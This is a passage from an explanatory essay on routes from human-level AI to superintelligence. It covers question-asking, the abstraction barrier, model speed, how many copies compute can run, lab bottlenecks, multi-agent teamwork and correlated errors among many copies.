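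Ord thinks the most important work is opening new fields. Probability theory let people state questions that they could not have stated before. The geometry of curved spaces and of four or more dimensions needed little advanced knowledge. Ord says that someone could have explained the main ideas to Euclid in an afternoon, yet nobody thought of them for two thousand years.

He doesn't claim that AI can't do such work, and he allows that it may learn to very soon. He thinks evidence is lacking because nobody has a good test for asking questions. Without one, developers also have no clear reward for training the skill.

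Patel replies that AI systems have solved a Millennium Prize problem without it. He accepts that they have done best where answers are easy to check, such as in finding counterexamples. But he thinks much valuable work consists of solving well-defined problems that people have already posed. He gives the transformer as an example of how much known ideas can achieve. Many researchers already knew about its most important ingredient, a mechanism called attention, before 2017. One of Patel's friends thinks they could have developed the transformer two years earlier.

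How much Ord's objection matters depends on the definition of superintelligence. Bostrom's 1998 definition requires scientific creativity, which surely includes finding good questions. Genewein and colleagues' definition requires an ASI to outperform tens of thousands of experts on a problem that someone has set. But working on a problem for ten years involves asking many smaller questions, so a machine that was bad at finding good questions would probably fail their standard too.

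### The abstraction barrier

A deeper version of the objection is that machines trained on human writing can't form new concepts, a limit called the abstraction barrier. Alexander Lerchner, a DeepMind researcher who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, bases this on the claim that computation only manipulates symbols. On his view, someone who experiences the world must first decide which parts of it the symbols stand for. Language models receive concepts such as force and cause ready-made from people, who worked them out over thousands of years.

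Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier by imagining a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with all of it limited to pre-Newtonian science. They think the model would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

That is probably true, but it would also be true of any person from that time. Getting from Newton to general relativity took people more than two centuries and many new measurements. A fairer test would be whether the model could get from what Newton had read and observed to Newton's theory. Too little text survives from before Newton to run exactly this test, but researchers could train models on text up to some later date and see which subsequent discoveries they make.

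AlphaZero's chess concepts are better evidence that machines can form new abstractions. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes how Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network in 2023 for ideas that human players did not have, then taught these ideas to four top grandmasters. So AlphaZero had formed concepts that were new to people and useful enough for experts to learn.

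But a language model, unlike AlphaZero, starts from human writing. One that then learns by trial and error, with rewards for correct proofs or working programs, falls somewhere between AlphaZero and a model trained only on human writing. Genewein and colleagues think a machine may have to learn concepts about the physical world from raw measurements and test its ideas by experiment, which could limit its progress to the speed of the experiments.

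It is also hard to say where recombination ends and a new concept begins. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) names three sources of novelty: abstraction, analogy and composition. Swanson's discovery was mostly composition, since he combined findings that others had already stated. But Ord's own list of great conceptual advances includes Descartes's union of geometry and arithmetic, two very old fields, which opened a new one. So a machine that is good only at making connections may sometimes produce new concepts.

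Genewein and colleagues suggest that even if the barrier kept each system near the human level, a very large group of them might still become superintelligent. The group's advantage would then have to come from speed, memory and numbers.

### A test on ordinary research work

Epoch AI has tested whether models can do its own staff's jobs. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They marked the models' work by the standard they expect of a colleague. The first round used 11 tasks and six models, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

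In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, had trouble picking out the most important findings, and preferred their own work to better work by people. But two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre.

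Ord and Lerchner would predict similar faults, but these could occur without a barrier to new concepts. A model that stops at its first attempt may have had little training on tasks where a second attempt earns a higher reward. The standard is also higher than the one for AGI, because a typical person couldn't do most of these tasks well enough to satisfy a research group.

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of general capability, yet Claude averaged 82% on these tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The general factor that the benchmarks share therefore leaves out something that matters in ordinary research work. This missing ability can also improve quickly, since the best average in the October round was only 65%.

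## 2023 to 2026: How fast the systems work and how many copies can run

An AI that did research only as well as an ordinary contractor could still transform research if it worked much faster or if a million copies ran at once. Good and Bostrom estimated the speed of digital minds by comparing neurons with electronic components, and found that a single component was faster by a factor of a million or more. Since 2023, researchers have been able to time language models directly and calculate how many copies a developer's chips could run. The measured speed advantage is far below a million, but the possible number of copies is very large.

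### How fast people work

People speak English at about 160 words a minute and read it at about 300. Thinking is harder to time, but in *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt cites a finding that people think in flashes of words, at about 380 words a minute, or about 4,200 if each flash is expanded into full sentences.

Steinhardt used the lower figure, about 500 tokens a minute or eight a second, which is close to how fast people can read or listen. The higher figure would be about 93 tokens a second, which is faster than most leading models write. So whether a model thinks faster than a person can depend on how human thinking speed is measured.

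Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, measure how much information people's actions carry instead of counting words. A typist who copies 120 words a minute makes ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is ten bits per second. Someone who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded must first memorise one of about 2⁶⁵ arrangements. A record holder did this in 5.5 seconds, which is 12 bits per second.

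Other activities give similar results, from about five bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. Zheng and Meister put the human rate at about ten bits per second. The senses take in roughly a billion bits per second, a hundred million times as much, and nobody has fully explained the gap.

The figure is approximate. Zheng and Meister's own table gives 13 bits per second for listening to English and 39 for speech in 17 languages, presumably because the two calculations make different assumptions about how predictable speech is. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) also describes Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's objection that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the nervous system.

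*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure measures how quickly a person can select which of several possible outcomes occurs, not how much computing the brain does. A chess player who thinks for five minutes and then picks one of 32 legal moves has produced only five bits, however good the move is.

### Tokens per second

In April 2023, Steinhardt's colleague Lev McKinney timed GPT-4 at about eight tokens a second, almost exactly Steinhardt's figure for human thought. Steinhardt expected the models of 2030 to be about five times as fast as people, with a likely range of 0.5 to 20 times.

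Leading models reached his central estimate early. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), they typically wrote 30 to 60 tokens a second this spring, about four to seven times the human rate he used.

Specialised chips can run models much faster than ordinary AI chips. An ordinary chip has to fetch the model's weights from separate memory to write each new token, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Cerebras makes chips the size of a dinner plate, with memory right beside the processors. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model* (2026) reported that the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 wrote 981 tokens a second on these chips, 6.7 times as fast as the quickest cloud service using ordinary AI chips and 23 times as fast as the median provider. In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Sol could write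 up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras chips, up to 14 times its standard speed.

| Person or model | Tokens per second | Multiple of Steinhardt's human thinking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Person speaking | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Person reading | 6.7 | 0.8 |
| Person thinking, by Steinhardt's figure | 8.3 | 1 |
| GPT-4, April 2023 | 8.2 | 1 |
| Typical leading models, spring 2026 | 30 to 60 | 4 to 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips | up to 750 | up to 90 |
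| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips | 981 | 118 |

### Time on whole tasks

Tokens per second measures how fast a model writes, not how fast it thinks. A model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning about something a person sees at a glance, or write a program in a minute that would take a programmer all afternoon. Steinhardt noted both problems and added that models tend to be wordy. He suggested thinking of a fast model as a sped-up worker with an unusual set of skills, not a sped-up human.

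The time a model takes to complete a whole task is therefore a better measure. The testing company Artificial Analysis calculates it by dividing the number of tokens a model writes by the model's output speed. In the company's *Comparison of Models*, GPT-6 Luna on its low setting took 0.6 minutes per task. The highest-scoring entry in its *LLM Leaderboard* took 41.5 minutes and scored 65 points, while the next entry took 14.1 minutes and scored 62. Developers can thus use a gain in speed for longer reasoning, in which case the user gets a better answer but saves no time.

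Comparing the speed of AI systems with that of people requires tasks that both have done. OSWorld 2.0 tests long jobs on an ordinary computer, most of which involve several programs. It has 108 jobs, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per job, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

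On these figures, Astra works about 2.4 times as fast as a person. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI simulated the timings and the agent does not finish every job. If the score meant that Astra finished 72.6% of the jobs and a person had to redo the rest, the average time would rise to about 66 minutes. Astra would then be only about 1.5 times as fast, even before counting the time spent finding the failures.

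This is partly because these jobs take many small steps, more than 250 on average in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). After each step, the agent has to look at the screen again and sometimes wait for a program to respond. Faster chips shorten the thinking between steps but not the waiting. The advantage should be larger for work that is almost entirely writing and reasoning, such as mathematics.

### Counting the copies

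Training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so a developer that has just finished training has enough chips to run a great many copies. To estimate how many, suppose the developer trains a model with *P* weights on *D* tokens, and the model is "dense", meaning it uses every weight for every token.

1. To write one token, the model uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition. That takes about 2*P* operations.
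2. Training on one token takes these operations plus about twice as many again to work out how each weight should change. That makes about 6*P* per token, or 6*PD* for the whole training run.
3. The same computing could therefore write 6*PD*/2*P* = 3*D* tokens.

The size of the model cancels out. A larger model costs more to run, but the developer also needed more chips to train it.

Suppose *D* is 15 trillion and training takes 90 days. The same chips could then generate 45 trillion tokens in another 90 days, or about 5.8 million a second. That is enough to run about 580,000 copies at ten tokens a second each, slightly above Steinhardt's human rate.

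But writing text uses chips less efficiently than training does, and each copy also has to read. Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6 illustrate the inefficiency. The model has a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, so a token takes about 64 billion operations. A rack of 72 recent NVIDIA chips can in principle do 720 quadrillion operations a second, enough for 11 million tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the rack actually writes about 400,000 tokens a second, or 1/28 of the theoretical maximum.

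Reading accounts for most of the difference. Epoch AI assumed the model reads 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes, so it processes nine tokens for each one written. The remaining factor of about three comes from the extra work of relating each token to earlier ones and from chips running below their peak speed. A similar reduction would cut the 580,000 copies to tens of thousands. That estimate is probably too low for an agent working on one long task, because the software can store the results of earlier reading instead of repeating all of it.

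Long reasoning further reduces the number of people whose work the copies can do. At Steinhardt's rate, an hour of human work equals about 30,000 tokens. If a model writes 120,000 tokens on a problem that a person could solve in an hour, four copies writing at that rate do the work of one person.

Other changes increase the number of copies that can run. Developers now train models partly on text that models generate, and they discard much of that text. Steinhardt estimated that, with one such method, each token used in training takes as much compute as running the model on 8.4 tokens, compared with three in the calculation above. This would allow 2.8 times as many copies.

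### Steinhardt's and Aschenbrenner's estimates

Steinhardt began with GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with enough computing power to write about 900 billion tokens. At human speed, that is 3,400 years of work. He then projected how much larger training runs would become by 2030, allowing for a possible shortage of text, and arrived at 1.8 million years of work, with a likely range of 400,000 to ten million years.

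By the formula, 1.8 million years corresponds to training on about 160 trillion tokens. The 15 trillion tokens in the example correspond to about 170,000 years. If Steinhardt's training run lasted just over a year, the developer could run about 1.5 million copies at human speed.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a much higher figure in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected a leading company to have the equivalent of tens of millions of 2020-era chips by 2027, and estimated from the price of GPT-4's output that they could produce about a trillion tokens an hour. Assuming that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, he calculated that this was equal to roughly 200 million people working day and night. Reserving half the chips for experiments would still leave the equivalent of 100 million people.

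Much of the disagreement comes from how many tokens a minute each estimate counts as one person. At Steinhardt's rate of 500 tokens a minute, Aschenbrenner's trillion tokens an hour would equal only 33 million people, or 17 million with half the chips set aside. Aschenbrenner also counted all of the company's chips, whereas Steinhardt counted only those used for training.

Aschenbrenner's figure of a trillion tokens an hour, or about 280 million a second, looks plausible in light of an estimate by Epoch AI. Epoch estimated that the 3.4 million NVIDIA Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could together generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second running Kimi K2.6. The low figure is for requests with 128,000 input tokens, and the high figure is for requests with 8,000.

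The world's Blackwell chips could run between 50 million and two billion copies at ten tokens a second each. But no single company owns all these chips, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that most AI computing probably does not go to the most advanced AI. Customers also want much of the capacity. Epoch AI put potential demand at between 200 million and four billion tokens a second, growing about tenfold a year. A developer that wanted a million copies for its own research would have to take some chips away from paying users. Kimi K2.6 was already well behind the best models in May, so a better model might need more computing per token.

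Even so, if each copy were as capable as a scientist, tens of thousands of copies would exceed the ten thousand that Solomonoff thought would match the whole computer science community.

### Trading copies for speed

A developer can run fewer copies and make each one faster. A chip normally serves many users at once, because it can fetch the model's weights once and use them for everybody. If the developer spreads the model over many more chips, each chip has fewer weights to fetch, so every token arrives sooner, but the chips produce fewer tokens in total.

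Steinhardt estimated that *k*³ copies can be replaced with one copy that runs *k*² times as fast. With *k* = 5, the 580,000 copies at ten tokens a second become 4,640 copies at 250 tokens a second, and total output falls fivefold. He expected this method to work for speed-ups of at least a hundredfold, though by his figures the NVIDIA chips of 2022 allowed less speed-up than those of 2020.

Running more copies helps with work that divides easily, such as checking a million separate contracts, while running each copy faster helps with work that must be done in order, such as a long proof. But faster copies also need help sooner. Steinhardt guessed that a model in 2030 could work for several human days before somebody had to correct or restart it. If that means three eight-hour days, a copy running at 125 times human speed would need help about every twelve minutes. People could not keep up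 with thousands of such copies, so other models would have to do most of the checking.

### How quickly capacity grows

In November, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6 times. Epoch AI expects the pace to slow. Its May article suggests that agent capacity grew faster partly because total memory speed has been growing faster than total computing power. Agents usually have long records to keep track of, so fetching data from memory limits them more than arithmetic does. The chip maker NVIDIA reports that its newer systems can run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as an earlier one, though this is a vendor's best case.

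If a developer's own capacity grew 4.6 times in a year, 580,000 copies would become 2.7 million. This assumes the model stays the same, but developers usually replace it with a better one that may cost more to run.

More efficient software helps as well. Genewein and colleagues estimate that improvements in hardware and software together cut the computing cost of the same AI work at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years. They warn that more advanced systems might need so much more computing that the savings disappear. But even if models stopped improving, a company with a fixed budget could run about a thousand times as many copies after five years.

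### Steps that do not speed up

Speed can't supply an ability that a mind lacks, as with Vinge's fast dog, and it doesn't speed up anything outside the machine. Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from extra processors, therefore applies to whole projects too. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the project becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

The table gives the overall speed-up.

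| Share of the time that speeds up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When faster thinking can't speed up half of the work, almost all of the possible gain comes from the first tenfold increase in thinking speed. A machine that thinks a million times as fast as a person then has hardly any advantage over one that thinks a hundred times as fast. But at the 2.4-fold speed in the OSWorld comparison, thinking often still takes longer than the rest of the work.

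Laboratory work contains many steps of this kind. Human cells in a dish typically divide about once a day, however quickly someone plans the experiment. A biology project might take a year, with six months spent reading, planning and analysing results and six months spent waiting for experiments. Thinking a hundred times as fast would cut the first six months to about two days, but the project would still take just over six months.

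Clinical trials limit the gain from speed even more. If a new drug takes ten years to develop, with six of them spent on trials, making everything else a hundred times as fast still leaves slightly more than six years. Chip design is mostly thinking, but manufacturing a modern chip takes months. If a new chip needs eighteen months of design and six months of manufacture and testing, making the design a hundred times as fast would cut the total from two years to a little over six months. Building a new factory, if one were needed, could add several years.

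80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* predicts that mathematics and philosophy would advance very quickly, while digital scientists in other fields would soon be held back by their inability to act in the physical world. Robotics would then, it predicts, become the most profitable activity. Robots could run experiments day and night, but they would still have to wait for cells to divide.

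### Making the slow part smaller

The formula treats the slow share as fixed, but a machine that plans better can reduce it, and this can matter more than extra speed. If better planning makes four out of five experiments in the biology project unnecessary, the waiting falls from half the original time to a tenth. With thinking a hundred times as fast, the whole project then becomes 9.5 times as fast. Without the better planning, even infinitely fast thinking could make it only twice as fast.

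Many copies can also plan experiments to run in parallel, as long as there are enough laboratories and no experiment depends on another's result. Some delays come from people's working hours. OpenAI's researchers often start a batch of computer experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning. The company expects the faster GPT-5.6 Sol to let them repeat this cycle several times a day, although AI experiments still need computing time of their own.

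Even clinical trials can become shorter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that trials are slow largely because many drugs barely work, which makes their benefit hard to detect. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the effect size, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. The main trial of Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine reached its final result in under four months in 2020, helped by its roughly 44,000 participants, the fast spread of the disease, and how well the vaccine worked.

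Simulation can replace some experiments. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape in minutes, while measuring it in a laboratory might take months. But AlphaFold learned from protein shapes that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and most of biology has no comparable collection of data. In fields without such data, AI systems would have to run many slow experiments before simulation could replace any of them.

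Planning also can't shorten every wait. If a drug's side effect takes ten years to appear, a trial has to last ten years to observe it. A good enough simulation might predict the side effect sooner, but regulators would need evidence that such predictions were reliable before accepting one in place of a trial.

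## 2023 to 2026: What many copies achieve together

A million copies of a human-level AI would amount to a superintelligence only if they could combine their work effectively. Genewein and colleagues count large collectives of AI agents as one of four possible routes from AGI to superintelligence. During training, copies can combine what they learn far more completely than people can. Once deployed, however, they have to cooperate much as people do, and they tend to make the same mistakes as one another.

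### Averaging what each copy has learned

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern neural networks, pointed out that identical copies have an advantage in training in his 2022 paper *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, and in talks and interviews after he left Google in 2023. Two identical networks can read different texts, work out how their weights should change, and average the changes. Each network then has what both have learned. People can't do this, because no two brains have the same connections, and a change that helps one would be useless in another. They have to put their knowledge into words, and the listener has to reconstruct it. Hinton compared the networks to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them has learned it.

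Developers rely on this whenever they train a large model:

1. They load the same weights onto many groups of chips, so that each group runs an identical copy.
2. Each copy reads a different batch of text and tries to predict every next token.
3. Each copy calculates, for every weight, which small change would have reduced its own errors.
4. The chips exchange these changes and average them.
5. Every copy makes the same average change, so the copies are identical again and can start on the next batch.

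Suppose one copy computes from its text that a certain weight should rise by 0.03, while another computes from different text that it should fall by 0.01. Both copies then raise the weight by the average, 0.01. The result is the same as if a single copy had read both batches before changing anything.

One round of changes to a trillion weights, at 16 bits each, is 16 trillion bits. Speech carries about 39 bits per second by one of Zheng and Meister's figures, so a person would need about 13,000 years to say that much aloud. The real gap is smaller, because most of those bits carry little information and engineers can compress them a great deal, but it is still enormous.

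Averaging works only while the copies stay nearly identical. If they train separately for too long, the same weight can come to serve different functions in different copies, and averaging may then damage all the copies. Extra copies also help less and less, because once the average change is accurate, basing it on more text hardly improves it.

Copies that work for customers don't normally pool their learning like this, because their weights stay fixed. They have to share what they find through files and messages, as people do, or wait for the developer to train the next version on records of their work, which usually takes weeks or months. Merging weight changes from copies at work would be faster, but could spread one copy's errors, or one customer's secrets, to all the others. For now, Solomonoff's idea of many experts in one head fits training much better than a team of agents.

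### Teams and single agents on the same budget

Ten agents may do better than one only because they use ten times as much computing. A fair test compares the team with one agent that thinks for longer, or with separate agents that never communicate, on the same computing budget. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies with this in mind. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team had beaten a single quick answer, the team did no better than one model that answered the question several times and combined its answers.

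Discussion can even make answers worse. In one experiment that *PACE* analyses, models working alone answered 67.0% of questions correctly on average. Five copies voting without seeing each other's answers got 74.7% right, but this fell to 71.5% after they discussed their answers.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi offers a simple model of why this happens. Suppose that in each round of discussion, an agent with the wrong answer switches to the right one with probability *a*, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability *b*. Discussion then lowers accuracy whenever the share of agents who are already right is above

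*a*/(*a* + *b*).

If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.2, the threshold is 60%. After one round, a group that starts with 50% right rises to 55%, but one that starts with 80% right falls to 70%.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, found something similar on longer tasks. They tested 260 combinations of model, team design and benchmark, and gave teams and single agents the same total number of steps. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent succeeded at more than about 45% of the tasks on its own.

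The kind of task mattered even more. In financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time and a team with a coordinator 63.1%, because its members could search different sources at once. In planning tasks from the game Minecraft, a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, the best team design 34.6% and the worst 17.0%. To build a wall, one agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one member to look up the recipe and another to check the supplies, which every member could already see, and only the third member did anything necessary.

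However, steps can differ in how much computing they use. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) instead compared single agents and teams with equal numbers of thinking tokens, on questions that required a chain of several facts. With 500 tokens, a single agent averaged 39.0% and the best of five team designs averaged 38.0%. With 100 tokens, too few for much reasoning, the single agent averaged 29.0% and the best team 37.0%.

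Tran and Kiela attribute the first result to information lost between agents. A message can't contain more information about the answer than its writer had, and it usually contains less, so one agent that sees everything should do at least as well as several that exchange messages. They add that this holds only if the agent can use everything it sees, so a team may do better when there is too much material for one agent to keep track of.

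*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports results a little more favourable to teams. With about the same amount of computing, debate scored 1.3 percentage points higher than a vote among repeated answers, and a system that combines several models scored 2.7 points higher. On short questions, then, the gain or loss from teamwork is usually small.

### A hundred agents for twelve hours

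Teams do better on long, open-ended work. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 100 copies of a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 12 tasks, including speeding up programs for AI chips, writing computer-checkable proofs and finding a way to exploit a security flaw. Each agent had 12 hours. A program scored every attempt, and only the best one counted.

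The researchers organised the 100 agents in three ways: separately, as one team, or as ten teams of ten. Team members had no manager or assigned roles, but they could post and read notes on a shared forum. Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. On the proof-writing task, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100, compared with 19.0 for the best separate agent. Ten teams of ten also beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30% on each of the four tasks where the researchers tested both.

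For example, on a task of classifying the points in a network, agents working separately scored 52.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 11.8. Teams of ten averaged 79.0, with a standard deviation of 8.5. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 attempts is typically 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of ten is 1.5 above it. That gives about 82 for the best of 100 agents and about 92 for the best of ten teams. A single large team makes only one attempt, so it can't pick the best of several results.

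By the same calculation, the best of a million copies' separate attempts is typically about 4.9 standard deviations above the average, only about 2.4 more than the best of a hundred.

Team members mostly reported what they had tried and how it scored. In one run, six of eight teammates adopted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying success helps a small team, but Wang and colleagues think it makes a large one settle on a single approach too soon. Large teams of 100 agents scored lower than those of 64 on all four tasks. But the researchers ran at most five large teams of each size, and in the largest teams the forum's index listed only the newest and unread posts, so a better forum might have helped. Bad habits can also spread through a group, as they did among the hundred agents in Google DeepMind's simulated mathematics conference.

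The budget could also go to one agent that works for longer. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) points out that this choice depends on how quickly a single agent improves with more computing. On the network task, doubling a single agent's time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7, while two agents that shared notes for 6 hours scored about five points more.

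Sharing notes also lets a system make good use of more computing. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes agents that write programs and prove them correct. An agent that worked through the problem in sequence could make about 22 calls to the model before starting over became the better use of computing, while a team that divided the problem and shared its progress could make about 1,200.

The best way to organise a team depends on the task. A coordinator helped on Kim and colleagues' financial tasks, but on three of Wang and colleagues' tasks, teams in which one agent assigned all the work did worse than agents working alone. The other agents had to wait for that agent and could learn of each other's findings only through it.

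### The Cohen–Lenstra proof

In December 2026, agents at Google DeepMind proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory. DeepMind announced the result in two papers, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). Ordinary whole numbers split into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger number systems. For example, if √−5 counts as a whole number, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5).

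Each system has a class group, which measures how badly unique factorisation fails there. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted what these groups look like on average. For systems built from the square root of a negative number, they predicted that, for any odd prime ℓ, the class group has on average exactly 2 members that give 1 when raised to the power ℓ.

Mathematicians had proved this for ℓ = 3 in 1971, but for ℓ = 5 they could not even show that the average was finite. The agents proved that it is 2. According to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), the agents belonged to two systems, Cogentic and Aletheia2, which ran on an internal version of Gemini 4. The main paper is 191 pages, and a companion paper with related results is 70. Cogentic also wrote the main theorems in Lean so that a computer could check them.

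The mathematician Carlo Pagano, the agents' only human collaborator, guided them, so the proof doesn't show what they would have achieved without help. But a week earlier, Google had posted six papers that Cogentic produced from the problem statements with no mathematician involved (杨, 2026, *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*). One of them improved a limit, unchanged since 1992, on the time needed to factorise large numbers.

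These results show that teams of agents can carry out very long pieces of research, but not how much the teamwork contributed. To measure that, DeepMind would have to give a single agent the same problems and budget.

### Why a million copies may be worth five judges

The main objection to relying on many copies is that they make the same mistakes. When a hundred people estimate the weight of an ox, some guess too high and others too low, so averaging their guesses cancels most of the error. Averaging doesn't help if all hundred use the same faulty scale.

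Statisticians measure this with the correlation between two judges' errors, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the consequence in a few lines. Suppose each judge's error has variance *v*, a measure of how widely it scatters. The average of *n* independent judges has variance *v*/*n*. With correlated errors, each judge also shares some error with the other *n* − 1, and the variance becomes

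*v*(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*.

The group is therefore only as reliable as

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. If ρ is 0.2, ten judges are worth 3.6 independent ones, a hundred are worth 4.8, and a million are worth almost exactly five. However many judges there are, they can never be worth more than 1/ρ.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. By the same measure, the people who judged these sentences were equivalent to 5.8. Together the models were right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best model alone. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%.

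These were different models, mostly from different companies, so copies of one model might do even worse. *SynthAVE* (2026) comes closer to measuring this, because several of its 21 judges came from the same family of models. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three older models, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people.

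| Judges | Correlation of errors | Most independent judges that any number could be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Human forecasters | 0.1 to 0.3 | 3 to 10 |
| Models from different families (*SynthAVE*) | 0.34 | 2.9 |
| Nine models judging sentences (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| Models from the same family (*SynthAVE*) | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| Three models forecasting (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 1.3 |

The forecasting figure probably overstates the problem. Two perfect forecasters would both give a 70% event a probability of 70%, so they would miss by the same amount whether or not it happened. Their errors would be perfectly correlated, although neither had made a mistake.

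Better models may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

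The formula describes copies that all judge the same question. It puts no limit on copies that divide up a job, such as a thousand copies that each read a different document. But if the model misunderstands a phrase, every copy will misread it.

### Different prompts, different models and checkable answers

The easiest remedy is to give each copy different instructions. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tested this on 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each problem and a vote to choose the answer. Some copies were told to start with small cases, for instance, and others to work backwards. With identical instructions, the model averaged 39.3 correct answers. Three mixtures of instructions scored 40, 40 and 38, so varying the instructions made no real difference. The copies' answers already varied because the software picks each token partly at random.

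Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, had more success with smaller and older models. Giving eight agents different personas raised their score on school mathematics problems from 90.5% to 93.7% when they voted, and from 75.4% to 85.7% when they debated. They also found that two agents that differed, for example, in their model or instructions could match or beat 16 identical ones.

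When different models vote on an answer, the weaker ones can outvote the best. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model alone was right 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the group had no reliable way to identify it.

Being able to check answers removes most of this difficulty. If a computer can check whether a proof is correct or a program is faster, one success is enough. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. A vote would almost certainly miss the right answer, but with checking, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of finding it and 500 have a 99% chance.

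The difference is clear on Nitarach's 50 problems, where the best result with voting was 42. According to the contest's organisers, the same model found the right answer to about 45.5 of the problems at least once in 20 attempts, and to about 49 in 100 attempts. The Cohen–Lenstra proof is a more extreme case, because a computer can check a Lean proof without any vote.

Shared weaknesses can still make every copy fail on the same problem. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that 67 leading models all failed on the same 5% or so of open-ended mathematics problems, over twice as many as a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between the models. No method of choosing among their answers could have solved those problems. But agents that work together can sometimes produce an answer that none of them would have found alone, as Wang and colleagues'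 proof task suggests.

Large numbers of copies should therefore help most in mathematics, programming and other fields where checking an answer is much easier than finding one, and least where nobody can tell a good answer from a merely plausible one, as in long-range political judgement.

### Copies compared with a human organisation

A company also combines many human-level minds, and it achieves far more than any of its members could alone. Its people specialise, but training a specialist takes years, so the company can't turn its lawyers into engineers when demand changes. Copies of a general model can switch roles within seconds. A developer could have 10,000 programmers in the morning and 10,000 accountants in the afternoon, provided the model is good at both jobs.

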